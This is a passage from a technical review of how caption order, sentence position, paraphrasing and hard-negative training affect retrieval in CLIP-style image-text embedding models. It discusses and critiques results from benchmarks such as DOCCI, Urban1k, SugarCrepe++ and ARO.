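Tests of order in embedding models have so far focused mainly on CLIP and its close relatives. Wu and Albreiki found that SigLIP's text encoder also favours the beginning of a caption, so the sigmoid loss doesn't prevent this preference. Among OpenAI's models, the larger ViT-L/14 depended more on position than ViT-B/16 in both the text and image encoders.

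A newer kind of embedding model processes both images and text with a multimodal language model. The model is typically prompted to summarise the image in one word, and the vector at the final token becomes the embedding. Such a model was trained on far more text than CLIP's text encoder, which might help it with reordered captions. But it still compresses a whole scene into one vector, so small objects could still be at a disadvantage.

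*SORCE* (2025) uses a text prompt to address that disadvantage when retrieving small objects in complex scenes. It finds that a simple prompt can direct the embedding toward particular content, so the same photograph can have one embedding that emphasises the cup and another that emphasises the dog. Like guided cropping, this requires knowing in advance what someone will search for.

*CORE* (2026) reports that embedding models of this kind still fail to distinguish scenes by which attribute belongs to which object, a weakness they share with CLIP. Rerankers, which are slower models that process the query and the candidate together, detect distinctions that the similarity between two embeddings misses. *CORE* therefore trains an embedding model to reproduce a reranker's ordering of candidates, which range from full matches, through partial matches and candidates with wrong attributes or objects,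 to complete mismatches. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model has the best overall average among the embedding models the paper evaluates.

Partial matches and wrong objects resemble the wrong captions in ComCO, so this training could plausibly give the last object in a list more weight. But neither *SORCE* nor *CORE* measures the effect of reordering the objects in a correct caption while the image stays the same. The preliminary paper's test would work on these models without changes, since it needs only an embedding of the image and one of each caption.

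## How sentence order affects long captions, and how to train against it

The captions so far have been lists or single sentences, but a detailed description of a photograph can run to a paragraph. CLIP's text encoder cuts captions off after 77 tokens. Newer versions accept longer captions but depend heavily on the opening sentence. They find the right image less often when that sentence is moved further back, even though the content is the same.

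### Making room for a paragraph

*Long-CLIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the two Zhang teams above) measured how much of a long caption CLIP uses. As CLIP received longer portions of the captions for 200 similar street scenes, its retrieval accuracy rose only slowly after the first 20 tokens. The paper's extended model kept improving on the same captions, so the later text did contain useful information. The paper attributes CLIP's slow rise to its poorly trained late positions.

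They therefore left the first 20 position embeddings alone and stretched the other 57 by a factor of four. Asokan, Wu and Albreiki (2025), in *FineLIP*, use the same method and spell out the arithmetic: 20 + (77 − 20) × 4 = 248 tokens. If $PE(p)$ is the old embedding for position $p$, the new one is

$$PE^*(p)=\begin{cases}PE(p) & p\le 20\\ (1-\alpha)\,PE(\lfloor q\rfloor)+\alpha\,PE(\lceil q\rceil) & p>20\end{cases}\qquad q=20+\frac{p-20}{4},\quad \alpha=q-\lfloor q\rfloor$$

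Position 30, for example, gets the average of the old embeddings for 22 and 23, and position 248 gets the old embedding for 77. (The formula printed in *Long-CLIP* divides the whole position by four, which would send position 21 back to the old position 5. The total of 248 fits the version above.)

Leaving the first 20 positions unstretched matters mostly for short captions. When Zhang and colleagues stretched all positions evenly and trained on long captions, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.4 to 55.1 percent. When they left the first 20 unstretched, it fell to 65.6 percent. Retrieval with long captions was 78.0 percent in both cases.

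The stretched model also needs training on long captions, and Zhang and colleagues used about a million from the ShareGPT4V collection. Each image has a full caption and a short summary. The model learns to match the full caption to the ordinary image embedding, and the summary to a simplified version of that embedding. To simplify the embeddings in a batch, the method finds the 32 directions along which they vary most and rebuilds each embedding from those directions alone. The aim is for the model to capture the details in an image and still represent what is most important.

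### Why the first sentence becomes a shortcut

The short caption in this recipe is simply the first sentence of the long one. This works because long captions nearly always open with an overview. Lavoie and colleagues give an example from ShareGPT4V that begins "This image captures a serene moment at a zoo" and goes on to describe the giraffes. They found the same structure in the three main test collections:

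- Urban1k has 1,000 street scenes with captions by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. They average 131 tokens.
- DOCCI has captions written by people, with an average of 142 tokens.
- DCI also has captions written by people. It supplies a short caption and a long one, and both start with a summary. Joined together, they average 174 tokens.

People and language models both tend to describe a picture from the general to the specific, and the captions in ShareGPT4V and Urban1k follow this order because a model wrote them. Lavoie and colleagues point out that passages cut from longer documents, which search systems often have to match to images, don't usually start with a general description.

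An encoder that already handles short captions can match most of these images from the summary alone, so training does little to make it use the rest. In Long-CLIP, the average cosine similarity between a DOCCI image and its text is higher for the summary (0.320) than for the full caption (0.308). Standard tests can't detect this reliance on the summary because their captions have the same structure as the training captions.

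### Empty sentences and swapped sentences

To see how much position matters, Lavoie and colleagues first tested encoders that had not been trained on long captions. They shortened each DOCCI caption to its first two sentences, which average 47 tokens and so fit into CLIP's window, and put one to five copies of "This is a photo." in front. These copies add almost no information but move the description further from the start.

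Retrieval got worse for all four models: OpenAI CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. It fell far more for the two SigLIP models, even with only one or two copies. They performed better than the other two without the copies, but no longer did with several. Truncation may add to the drop at five copies, which push the average caption slightly past SigLIP's limit of 64 tokens. It can't explain much of the drop after one copy, which adds only about five tokens.

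A second test swapped the two sentences. All four models retrieved fewer correct captions for DOCCI images, and SigLIP 2 dropped the most, by 8.5 percentage points. For both SigLIP models, the swap cancelled the benefit of having a second sentence. Neither SigLIP model has a causal mask in its text encoder, so these results add to the evidence that a model can favor the start of a caption without causal attention.

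The swap matters less on Urban1k, at least for OpenAI's model. Its accuracy rose by 0.1 points when it searched for images and fell by 1.3 when it searched for captions. Lavoie and colleagues suspect that the model's low accuracy on this dataset leaves less room for a drop. The summaries are also less useful there, because many street scenes could share the same one. When Lavoie and colleagues deleted the second sentence, OpenAI's model lost 21.5 points on Urban1k but only 9.5 on DOCCI.

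### Position and lost information

Long-CLIP can process the entire caption, but it still depends on the opening summary. It found the right image 9.7 points less often when Lavoie and colleagues swapped the first and fourth sentences of DOCCI captions, and 17.1 points less often when they removed the first sentence. *MulCLIP* (2025) shows that most captions in DOCCI and DCI have 3 to 10 sentences, so the fourth sentence is fairly far into a typical caption.

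The two losses have different causes. The swap keeps every sentence, so its 9.7-point loss comes from the order alone, including any confusion caused by opening with a detail. Removing the summary takes away information, which would hurt any model, but it also moves the other sentences forward, which should help a model that favours early text. The 17.1-point loss therefore can't be split neatly into a part for position and a part for content.

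If a model's results barely depend on where the summary appears, its losses show roughly how much of the drop comes from the summary's content. DeBias-CLIP, which Lavoie and colleagues trained to depend less on the first sentence, is close to such a model. The table shows how many points four larger models (ViT-L/14) lose on DOCCI when searching for images. SmartCLIP is another long-caption model, and TULIP encodes relative rather than absolute positions.

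| Model | Summary swapped with fourth sentence | Summary removed |
|---|---|---|
| Long-CLIP | 8.7 | 18.3 |
| TULIP | 7.3 | 16.1 |
| SmartCLIP | 6.9 | 15.9 |
| DeBias-CLIP | 2.0 | 12.1 |

DeBias-CLIP's score barely changes with the swap but still drops 12.1 points without the summary. If that drop comes mainly from missing information, then so do about two thirds of the 18.3 points that Long-CLIP loses. Lavoie and colleagues didn't try deleting another sentence of similar length, which would be a better control.

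Wu and Albreiki's single-segment test separates the effect of content from that of position more directly. On Urban1k, the opening segment gave the best retrieval at every position, so it has the most informative content as well as the best position.

TULIP's collapse in the padding test probably had more to do with the unfamiliar padding than with how TULIP handles ordinary text. In the table, where real sentences come before the summary, TULIP loses slightly less than Long-CLIP.

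### Attention to late tokens

Lavoie and colleagues also examined attention in the last layer of the text encoder. For a caption's end marker, which becomes the text embedding, they recorded the raw score for each token $j$,

$$m_j=\frac{q_{\text{end}}\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $q_{\text{end}}$ and $k_j$ are vectors that the layer computes from the end marker and the token, and $d$ is their length. A softmax then turns these scores into attention weights. They averaged the scores at each position over all DOCCI captions, counting only captions long enough to have text there.

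In Long-CLIP, the average score falls steadily after about the first ten positions. SmartCLIP's falls more gently, and DeBias-CLIP's stays roughly level beyond position 50. In all three models, the earliest text scores highest. On DOCCI, that text is the summary, which is about 25 tokens long.

To test whether the first sentence gets more attention because of its position or because it is a summary, they repeated the measurement with the first and fourth sentences swapped. Early positions still scored highest, but scores between positions 50 and 100, where the summary now stood, rose by about 0.2, which multiplies a token's weight by about 1.2 relative to the others. The encoder evidently gives extra attention to both early positions and the summary. As with the image encoder, attention in one layer is only indirect evidence of what ends up in the embedding.

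### Training with the summary left out

DeBias-CLIP changes only the short caption in Long-CLIP's recipe and how much it counts. It adds nothing to the network. Here is a caption of five sentences, numbered for reference:

1. A dog sits beside a cup in a bright kitchen.
2. The dog is brown with a white chest.
3. The cup is blue and has a chipped handle.
4. A wooden table stands by the window.
5. Two books lie on the floor.

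The model still trains on this full caption in its original order. Long-CLIP would use sentence 1 as the short caption, but DeBias-CLIP builds a different one in three steps.

First, it drops the summary, which leaves sentences 2 to 5. It then draws a random number between 1 and $n-1$, where $n$ is the number of sentences in the full caption, and picks that many of the remaining sentences in random order. If the number is 2, the result might be "A wooden table stands by the window. The dog is brown with a white chest." This text has 17 tokens if each word and full stop counts as one.

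The third step adds padding in front. With its start and end markers, the text fills 19 of the 248 places, and 229 padding tokens would normally follow it. DeBias-CLIP moves a random number of them to the front:

$$n_{\text{pre}}\sim\mathcal U\{0,1,\dots,n_{\text{post}}\},\qquad n_{\text{post}}\leftarrow n_{\text{post}}-n_{\text{pre}}$$

If $n_{\text{pre}}$ is 100, the start marker stays in position 1, padding fills positions 2 to 101, and the text about the table and the dog's white chest fills positions 102 to 118. The end marker comes next, followed by the remaining 129 padding tokens. Without the padding before the text, the sampled captions would usually sit near the start, and the late position embeddings would get little training.

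The training loss combines both captions. Let $v$ be the embeddings of the images in a batch, $u^{\ell}$ those of the full captions and $u^{s}$ those of the sampled ones. With $f(v)$ as Long-CLIP's simplified image embeddings and $L$ as the ordinary contrastive loss, the total is

$$\mathcal L=\lambda\,L\bigl(f(v),u^{s}\bigr)+(1-\lambda)\,L\bigl(v,u^{\ell}\bigr)$$

Long-CLIP gives both terms equal weight. Lavoie and colleagues found the best compromise between short and long captions at $\lambda=0.1$, and values above 0.25 made retrieval worse for both. At $\lambda=0.1$, nine tenths of the weight is on captions that still open with the summary, and the remaining tenth, on captions without it, is enough to change the encoder's behaviour considerably.

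### What the training achieves

When the starting point is OpenAI's base-sized model, swapping the first and fourth sentences lowers DeBias-CLIP's DOCCI score by 3.5 points and Long-CLIP's by 9.7. With DeBias-CLIP's training, SigLIP still loses 6.1 points and SigLIP 2 loses 6.5. Before any training on long captions, the SigLIP models were also the most affected by added and swapped sentences, which is consistent with Lavoie and colleagues' suspicion that the remaining sensitivity comes from pretraining.

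The sampled captions resemble the altered captions in the tests, since both lack the summary or have their sentences out of order. Some of the improvement may come from training on such texts. That is acceptable if the goal is an encoder that handles reordered captions, but the improvement is weaker evidence of how the encoder handles other changes to a text, such as rewording.

DeBias-CLIP also does better on unaltered captions. The table shows how often, in percent, the base-sized models rank the right image first as Lavoie and colleagues add changes one at a time. Flickr30k, like COCO, has short captions.

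| Training | COCO | Flickr30k | Urban1k | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-CLIP | 40.4 | 34.1 | 79.5 | 71.4 |
| + three passes through the data instead of one | 40.6 | 33.9 | 82.7 | 75.2 |
| + summary dropped from the short caption | 42.2 | 35.7 | 92.6 | 80.9 |
| + random sampling of sentences | 41.9 | 35.8 | 92.5 | 80.8 |
| + padding in front | 43.0 | 36.6 | 93.0 | 79.7 |

Longer training accounts for 3.8 of the 8.3 points gained on DOCCI. Dropping the summary adds 5.7, sampling makes almost no difference, and padding then lowers the result by about a point. The 8.3-point gain is based on an accuracy of 79.7 percent for the finished model, but two other tables in the paper give 80.0. The 79.7 may be a copying error, since it also appears as the model's image-to-caption accuracy. Padding lowers accuracy on DOCCI with either figure. Comparing models after equal training removes the effect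 of training length. After a single pass, DeBias-CLIP reaches 78.4 percent on DOCCI, 7 points above Long-CLIP.

Padding most clearly helps with short captions, although it was meant to train the late positions. Lavoie and colleagues suggest that it keeps the sampled details away from the first positions, so those positions train mostly on summaries, which resemble CLIP's original captions. The exact amount of padding hardly matters, since a fixed 20 or 40 tokens works about as well as a random number.

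These comparisons use captions in their normal order, so they don't show which step makes the model less sensitive to reordering. Repeating the swap test for each row of the table would show this.

Dropping the summary also helps with another training method, SmartCLIP, which cuts captions off after a random number of sentences and so always includes the first. When Lavoie and colleagues kept the full caption except for its first sentence, SmartCLIP's accuracy rose from 87.4 to 92.5 percent on Urban1k and from 78.0 to 81.8 percent on DOCCI, but barely changed on COCO.

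Changing how the text encoder pools its tokens did not help. Lavoie and colleagues averaged all the token vectors instead of using the end marker's vector, so that late words contributed directly to the embedding. Long-CLIP then lost 11.0 points in the swap test, compared with 10.4 with the end marker's vector in the same experiment. Each token's vector passes through 12 layers of attention before averaging, so an even average of the tokens does not necessarily weight the sentences evenly.

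### Random shuffling in other encoders

A newer comparison in *HyFL-CLIP* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) finds a much smaller effect of order. The paper alters captions from DOCCI, DCI, Urban1k and Long-DCI (a version of DCI with only the long captions) by either removing the first sentence or shuffling all sentences at random, and repeats each test five times. The table gives average accuracy in percent for base-sized models. The first column averages the paper's results for unaltered captions over both search directions.

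| Model | Unaltered | Shuffled | First sentence removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-CLIP | 63.2 | 61.8 | 55.4 |
| FineLIP | 72.8 | 73.4 | 64.2 |
| HiMo-CLIP | 74.0 | 72.9 | 64.4 |
| HyFL-CLIP | 75.4 | 76.2 | 68.2 |

Jang and colleagues report larger relative drops than these scores give. They list 19.45 percent for Long-CLIP without the first sentence, but a fall from 63.2 to 55.4 is 12.3 percent. Their figures match the scores only if one divides the drop by the original accuracy twice, which also exaggerates the differences between models because it inflates the drop more when the original accuracy is lower. Corrected, the drops range from 9.6 percent for HyFL-CLIP to 12.9 percent for HiMo-CLIP. In percentage points, HyFL-CLIP and Long-CLIP lose nearly the same amount, 7.2 and 7.8.

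HyFL-CLIP places embeddings in a curved space suited to hierarchies and trains the embedding of a whole caption to stay close to a summary of its tokens. Its advantage is clearer when half of all words are missing at random, where it loses 5 points and the other three lose 14 or 15.

Shuffling lowers Long-CLIP's average by only 1.4 points, which is hard to reconcile with the 9.7-point loss from Lavoie and colleagues' swap. The average covers eight results (four datasets, two directions), so their combined loss is about 11 points. If finding DOCCI images accounted for 9.7 of these, the other seven results together would have lost less than 2 points. DOCCI captions average seven sentences, according to Wu and Albreiki. Random shuffling sometimes leaves the summary first in a caption of that length, but on average it moves the summary to fourth place, as the swap does.

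The datasets may explain part of the gap, since order mattered less for OpenAI's CLIP on Urban1k, and DCI captions can contain two summaries. Results for each dataset under both kinds of reordering would show whether the studies really disagree. Until then, the swap is the more informative test because it moves the summary a known distance in every caption.

### Irrelevant sentences and longer captions

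Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the Wu and colleagues who examined ARO) introduced HiMo-CLIP. Like Long-CLIP, it trains on full captions and on a simplified version of each pair, but it simplifies the text embedding instead of the image embedding. They tested it by inserting irrelevant text at random places in DOCCI captions. For instance, they added "In the city where cats outnumber humans" to the start of a description of four lamps.

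Their Semantic Stability Index is the average percentage by which the matching score changes. If a caption has the score $s$ before the insertion and $s'$ after it, the change is

$$100\cdot\frac{|s-s'|}{|s|}$$

Wu and colleagues calculate this for several increasingly complete versions of each caption, average the results for each image, and then across all images. Lower values mean more stable scores. For the lamps, Long-CLIP's score fell 13 percent, from 0.254 to 0.221, while HiMo-CLIP's fell about 5 percent, from 0.273 to 0.260.

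Wu and colleagues also checked whether scores rise as a caption becomes more complete. The table shows how often the full DOCCI caption scores higher than its first half, and how strongly score correlates with completeness across several steps. FG-CLIP is another encoder trained on detailed captions.

| Model | Stability index | Full caption scores higher (%) | Correlation with completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
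| HiMo-CLIP | 4.63 | 98.0 | 0.88 |
| FineLIP | 8.72 | 98.5 | 0.83 |
| FG-CLIP | 10.89 | 94.1 | 0.75 |
| Long-CLIP | 11.45 | 16.7 | −0.55 |
| TULIP | 12.99 | 89.2 | 0.67 |

The stability index is harder to interpret than the swap test. An inserted sentence pushes back the text after it, as the copies of "This is a photo." do, but it also adds a false or irrelevant statement. If that statement is that cats outnumber humans, the caption arguably should score lower for a picture of lamps. The index also doesn't measure how much higher the right caption scores than the wrong ones. Wu and colleagues don't break the results down by where they inserted the text, so the index can't show whether inserting it at the start does more harm.

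Long-CLIP's negative correlation agrees with the DOCCI similarities that Lavoie and colleagues measured. For a picture of a stuffed deer, Long-CLIP's score falls from 0.371 with the opening of the caption to 0.267 with the full text. Training on the summary as a separate caption is a likely cause of the negative correlation. When Wu and colleagues trained a model on only full captions, without the simplified text embeddings, the correlation was already 0.69. But they trained it for ten passes through the data, and Long-CLIP was trained for one, so the summary may not be the only cause.

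Stable scores are useful only if they still change when the caption's content changes. Jang and colleagues replaced a single word in each Urban1k caption with one of a different meaning and checked whether the original scored higher. It did in 54.0 percent of cases with Long-CLIP and 52.9 percent with HiMo-CLIP, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. HiMo-CLIP's scores are the most stable of the five under irrelevant insertions, but the model does little better than guessing at detecting a single wrong word.

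## Whether paraphrases of a caption get the same score

People looking for the same photograph usually word their queries differently, and CLIP can rank different photographs at the top even when the queries mean the same thing. *Fine-tuning CLIP Text Encoders with Two-step Paraphrasing* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "A newly married couple walking down a street" and "A recently wed couple strolling down a road", which get different top results even though they also mention everything in the same order.

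A test of this weakness needs wrong captions as well as paraphrases, because an encoder that ignored wording entirely would otherwise pass.

### A right caption, a reworded one and a wrong one

Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), in *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*, combined the two requirements. They started from SugarCrepe, which pairs COCO photographs with a correct caption and a similarly worded incorrect one, and added a second correct caption in different words. SugarCrepe++ has 4,757 examples. The incorrect caption swaps two objects in 245 of them and two attributes in 666. In the rest, it replaces an object (1,652), an attribute (788) or a relation (1,406).

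Mistral 7B, a small open language model, wrote the second correct caption from the first, using a prompt with rules and worked examples. The program repeated the request if the output copied the original or contained extra text. A second instance of the model then classified the two captions as equivalent or not, and if they were not, the program requested another rewrite. Neither instance received the photograph, so two experts checked the captions against the images and corrected the remaining errors.

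Write $P_1$ and $P_2$ for the right captions and $N$ for the wrong one. A model passes the image-to-text test on image $I$ if both right captions score higher than the wrong one:

$$s(I,P_1)>s(I,N)\quad\text{and}\quad s(I,P_2)>s(I,N)$$

The text-only test leaves out the image and requires the two right captions to be closer to each other than either is to the wrong one:

$$s(P_1,P_2)>s(N,P_2)\quad\text{and}\quad s(P_1,P_2)>s(N,P_1)$$

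Random scores would pass each test a third of the time. Here is one of the examples from the benchmark, with invented matching scores:

| Caption | Status | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "A tractor and two boats beside the water" | right | 0.31 |
| "A tractor and two boats far from the water" | wrong | 0.29 |
| "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water" | right, reworded | 0.27 |

SugarCrepe compares only the first two captions, so a model with these scores passes. The model fails SugarCrepe++ because the reworded caption scores below the wrong one. The first caption may have scored high partly because of its phrasing.

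The rewording also mentions the boats before the tractor. If the tractor is the larger object, the first-mention preference alone could lower the score, so a failure on SugarCrepe++ can come from the order of the objects as well as the vocabulary. The test also checks only the ranking, so scores of 0.40 and 0.20 for the two right captions would pass if the wrong one got 0.19.

### Results for models and people

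Each cell gives image-to-text accuracy, then text-only accuracy, in percent. OpenAI's model is the ViT-B/32, from which NegCLIP and SVLC derive. SVLC was trained on wrong captions in which rules or a language model replaced a word. The human results come from four graduate students, who each picked out the wrong caption in 150 examples.

| | Swapped objects | Swapped attributes | Replaced object | Replaced attribute | Replaced relation |
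|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 / 96.7 | 96.7 / 93.3 | 100 / 95.0 | 100 / 98.3 | 100 / 96.7 |
| OpenAI CLIP | 45.2 / 19.7 | 45.2 / 33.0 | 86.8 / 83.7 | 65.6 / 59.1 | 56.3 / 38.6 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | 45.6 / 29.8 | 57.4 / 52.1 | 94.1 / 90.4 | 76.4 / 72.8 | 59.5 / 53.5 |
| NegCLIP | 55.3 / 34.7 | 58.0 / 56.5 | 89.5 / 94.6 | 69.4 / 76.3 | 52.3 / 51.6 |
| SVLC | 43.0 / 18.9 | 48.4 / 34.6 | 80.9 / 91.6 | 57.0 / 66.9 | 47.3 / 51.3 |

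CLIP does worst on swaps, as its near-chance results on ARO's swapped attributes would suggest. OpenCLIP's ViT-bigG/14 has about 17 times as many parameters as OpenAI's model and was trained on five times as many pairs, yet it does no better on swapped objects. The percentages for swapped objects are consistent with 228 examples rather than 245. With a sample that small, CLIP's 45.2 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 39 to 52, so small differences between models on swapped objects mean little.

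Adding a reworded correct caption to the test changes how NegCLIP compares with CLIP. When the wrong caption replaces a relation, NegCLIP scores 74.5 percent and CLIP 70.5 percent on the old two-caption test, but NegCLIP scores 52.3 percent and CLIP 56.3 percent on the new one. Of the relation examples that each model gets right on the old test, CLIP fails a fifth on the new test and NegCLIP fails three in ten.

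In *Sensitivity of Generative VLMs to Semantically and Lexically Altered Prompts*, Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024) listed the three captions in a prompt and asked GPT-4o, a generative model, to pick the incorrect one. Its accuracy changed with the phrasing of the question and the order of the captions. With one prompt, its accuracy on replaced relations fell from 71.2 to 58.7 percent when the incorrect caption moved from first place to last.

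### How far the text encoder is to blame

Dumpala and colleagues call the text encoder the main bottleneck because the models do worse on the text-only test than on the image-to-text test, and because NegCLIP improves on both. The first argument compares two tests of different difficulty. The text-only test measures how similar the wrong caption is to a right caption that shares nearly all its words, which the image-to-text test never does.

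The pattern also has exceptions. NegCLIP's text-only accuracy is higher than its image-to-text accuracy when the wrong caption replaces an object or an attribute. SVLC's text-only accuracy is 8 to 13 points above CLIP's in the three replacement groups, but its image-to-text accuracy is 6 to 9 points lower. A model that compares captions with each other more accurately evidently doesn't always match them to images more accurately.

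Encoders trained only on text help show which failures are particular to CLIP. Among the nine that Dumpala and colleagues highlight, the best reaches 47.4 percent on swapped objects, so grouping sentences by who does what is generally hard for single-vector text encoders. On replaced relations, however, all nine score at least 70 percent, while CLIP scores 38.6. A text encoder can therefore learn that "beside" is closer in meaning to "next to" than to "far from", but CLIP learns it poorly from its training.

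### Templates and one-word changes

Lee's Language-Guided Invariance Probing measures how much a score changes when a caption is reworded, which SugarCrepe++ doesn't do. It uses up to six paraphrases of each COCO caption. Most are simple templates, such as "a photo of {caption}" and "In this image, {caption}". Others use a synonym, the passive voice or a different phrase order.

To make the wrong captions, the program searches each caption for a word on one of three short lists (11 colours, five numbers and 11 objects) and replaces the first match with another word from the same list. "A cat sitting on top of a bike" can become "A person sitting on top of a bike". The program does not distinguish between word senses, so it treats "orange" as a colour even when the caption is about fruit.

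The invariance error is the average absolute change in score between a caption $c$ and its paraphrase $c'$:

$$E_{\text{inv}}=\text{mean}\,\lvert s(I,c)-s(I,c')\rvert$$

The sensitivity gap is the average of $s(I,c)-s(I,c^{\dagger})$, where $c^{\dagger}$ is the caption with one word changed. The positive rate is the share of cases in which this difference is positive, so guessing would give 0.5. The last column of the table is the invariance error divided by the sensitivity gap.

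| Model | Invariance error | Sensitivity gap | Positive rate | Error ÷ gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02 ViT-L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.896 | 0.17 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.898 | 0.17 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.908 | 0.20 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.866 | 0.33 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.009 | 0.027 | 0.873 | 0.33 |
| SigLIP 2 base, 224 pixels | 0.041 | 0.008 | 0.649 | 5.1 |
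| SigLIP large, 384 pixels | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.538 | 6.5 |
| SigLIP base, 224 pixels | 0.055 | −0.017 | 0.474 | – |
| SigLIP base, 384 pixels | 0.058 | −0.021 | 0.464 | – |

Lee ranks EVA02 and the large OpenCLIP models highest. EVA02 has the smallest invariance error, but OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 is just as stable relative to the gap. For OpenAI's models, an average paraphrase moves the score a third as far as a wrong word does. These models detect a changed object far more reliably than a changed number. ViT-B/16's positive rate is 0.955 for objects, 0.827 for colours and 0.665 for numbers.

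The SigLIP results are hard to believe. They suggest that the model can't tell a cat from a person in a caption, yet SigLIP ranks the right photograph first for about half of COCO captions and holds up best when ComCO's large object comes last. In Lee's examples, SigLIP gives even the correct captions negative cosine similarities. A mistake in how the test prepared SigLIP's inputs, such as the wrong padding, seems a more likely cause of the gap than the sigmoid loss, which is Lee's explanation, because that loss also trains matching pairs to score above mismatched ones. These rows need an independent check before anyone draws conclusions about SigLIP from them.

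Even for the other models, a small invariance error is weak evidence that real paraphrases get similar scores. Adding "a photo of" keeps every word of the caption in its original order, and web captions often contain such phrases. A new sentence structure can change which object comes first, how far apart related words are and which words appear. When Lee measured template changes and more elaborate rewordings separately, the elaborate ones raised the error from 0.004 to 0.009 for EVA02, from 0.008 to 0.011 for OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 and only slightly for OpenAI's models. EVA02 therefore loses most of its advantage when the rewording goes beyond templates.

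The rewordings in the elaborate group are fairly mild. Some only add a phrase such as "in the scene", and most keep far more of the original sentence than SugarCrepe++'s second captions do.

Mild rewording can still change which caption scores higher when it favours the wrong one. Lee also reworded captions before changing a word in them. With OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the original caption then scored higher than the altered one in 74.7 percent of cases, down from 86.6 percent without the rewording. EVA02's rate stayed at about 90 percent.

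### How training on wrong captions penalises harmless edits

Training on hard negatives is the usual fix for an encoder that overlooks small changes in meaning. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, argue that it creates a new problem. If every edited caption in training is wrong, a model can lower its loss by learning to detect edits without learning which ones change the meaning. It would then also lower the score of an edit that keeps the meaning the same.

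To test this, they added a hard positive, an edited caption that is still right, to 56,191 cases from two existing benchmarks. The cases come in two kinds:

- In 28,748 swap cases from ARO, the original might be "the crouched cat and the open door". The hard negative exchanges the adjectives, and the hard positive exchanges the whole phrases to give "the open door and the crouched cat".
- In 27,443 replacement cases from VL-CheckList, the original might be "cutting board next to pan". The hard negative has "far from", and the hard positive has "near".

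The table gives percentages for models derived from OpenAI's ViT-B/32. "Original" is the share of cases in which the original caption scores above the wrong one, and "both" is the share in which the hard positive does too. "Split" is the share in which exactly one of the two correct captions scores above the wrong one. Kamath and colleagues call this brittleness. DAC combines SVLC's kind of hard negatives with several generated captions per image. A language model writes these captions for DAC-LLM, and a captioning model writes them for DAC-SAM by describing segments of the image.

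| Model | Replacement: original | Both | Split | Swap: original | Both | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 23.2 | 60.5 | 49.6 | 21.7 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 | 21.5 | 70.9 | 56.7 | 26.4 |
| SVLC | 76.6 | 44.5 | 39.9 | 72.4 | 61.6 | 20.8 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 40.1 | 72.0 | 61.1 | 21.6 |
| DAC-SAM | 88.3 | 58.2 | 31.7 | 69.5 | 56.5 | 25.6 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
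| People | 97 | 97 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

(The main table in the paper repeats DAC-SAM's attribute results in place of its replacement averages. The values here are averages recalculated from the detailed results for relations and attributes.)

The problem is clearest in DAC-LLM. It beats CLIP by 26 points on the original replacement test, but by only 2 when the synonym must also score above the wrong caption. Subtracting the columns shows that DAC-LLM scores only the original above the wrong caption in 38.7 percent of replacement cases, and only the synonym in 1.4 percent. The corresponding figures for CLIP are more balanced, at 14.8 and 8.4 percent, so DAC-LLM has developed a strong bias against the edited version.

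The average scores fit this explanation. CLIP gives the original caption 0.234, the wrong one 0.226 and the synonym 0.229. DAC-LLM gives them 0.160, 0.134 and 0.131, so the synonym scores below the wrong caption. The original also scores much lower than it does with CLIP, which matters to anyone who uses the raw score, for instance to filter web data.

Some of the synonyms are poor, which could exaggerate the effect. More than a third of the relation cases replace "in" with "within", as in "white horse within field", and others turn "eating woman" into "ingesting woman". Lower scores for these captions are partly justified. Still, the human annotators ranked them above the wrong captions almost every time, and the same odd wording caused a much smaller drop for CLIP than for DAC-LLM.

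NegCLIP doesn't show the same damage. Its share of replacement cases where both correct captions rank highest is 5 points above CLIP's, and its share of split cases is slightly lower. Training on hard negatives can therefore help with hard positives too, depending on how the negatives are made. NegCLIP was trained on swapped words, while SVLC and DAC were trained on replacements and do badly on replacements. Kamath and colleagues find that training on one kind has some effect on the other, but usually a weaker one than on the kind used in training.

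The swap cases also test reordering directly, since the hard positive only changes which phrase comes first. For CLIP, reordering the correct caption changes whether it scores higher than the wrong one in 21.7 percent of cases. These are divided almost evenly between cases where only the original order scores higher and cases where only the reverse order does. NegCLIP is more accurate overall, but its outcome changes in 26.4 percent of cases, which is consistent with its large losses on reordered ComCO captions.

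### Adding harmless edits to the training

Kamath and colleagues then trained CLIP on both hard negatives and hard positives. To make the hard positives, they used Llama 2, an open language model, to reword COCO captions by replacing a word with a synonym or swapping the parts on either side of "and". The training set has 591,753 original captions, each with a hard negative and a hard positive. The table compares this model with one they trained only on hard negatives.

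| Training | Replacement: original | Both | Split | Swap: both | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard negatives only | 73.9 | 55.7 | 21.0 | 60.5 | 25.1 |
| Hard negatives and hard positives | 69.0 | 58.0 | 16.9 | 61.1 | 22.9 |

Training on hard positives makes the model less brittle but worse at the original replacement test. The gain comes entirely from attributes, where the share of cases with both correct captions ranked on top rises from 60.8 to 67.7 percent. For relations, it falls from 52.6 to 51.9 percent. Llama 2 tended to replace nouns and adjectives and rarely relations. Kamath and colleagues suspected this was why relations didn't improve, but a training set with more reworded relations didn't change the results significantly.

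Training on one kind of harmless edit doesn't carry over to the other. A model whose only harmless training edits were replacements has a split share of 26.5 percent on swaps, higher than a model trained with hard negatives alone. A model trained without hard negatives has the lowest split share on replacements (15.8 percent), but it scores the original caption above the wrong one in only 58.5 percent of cases, less often than CLIP does.

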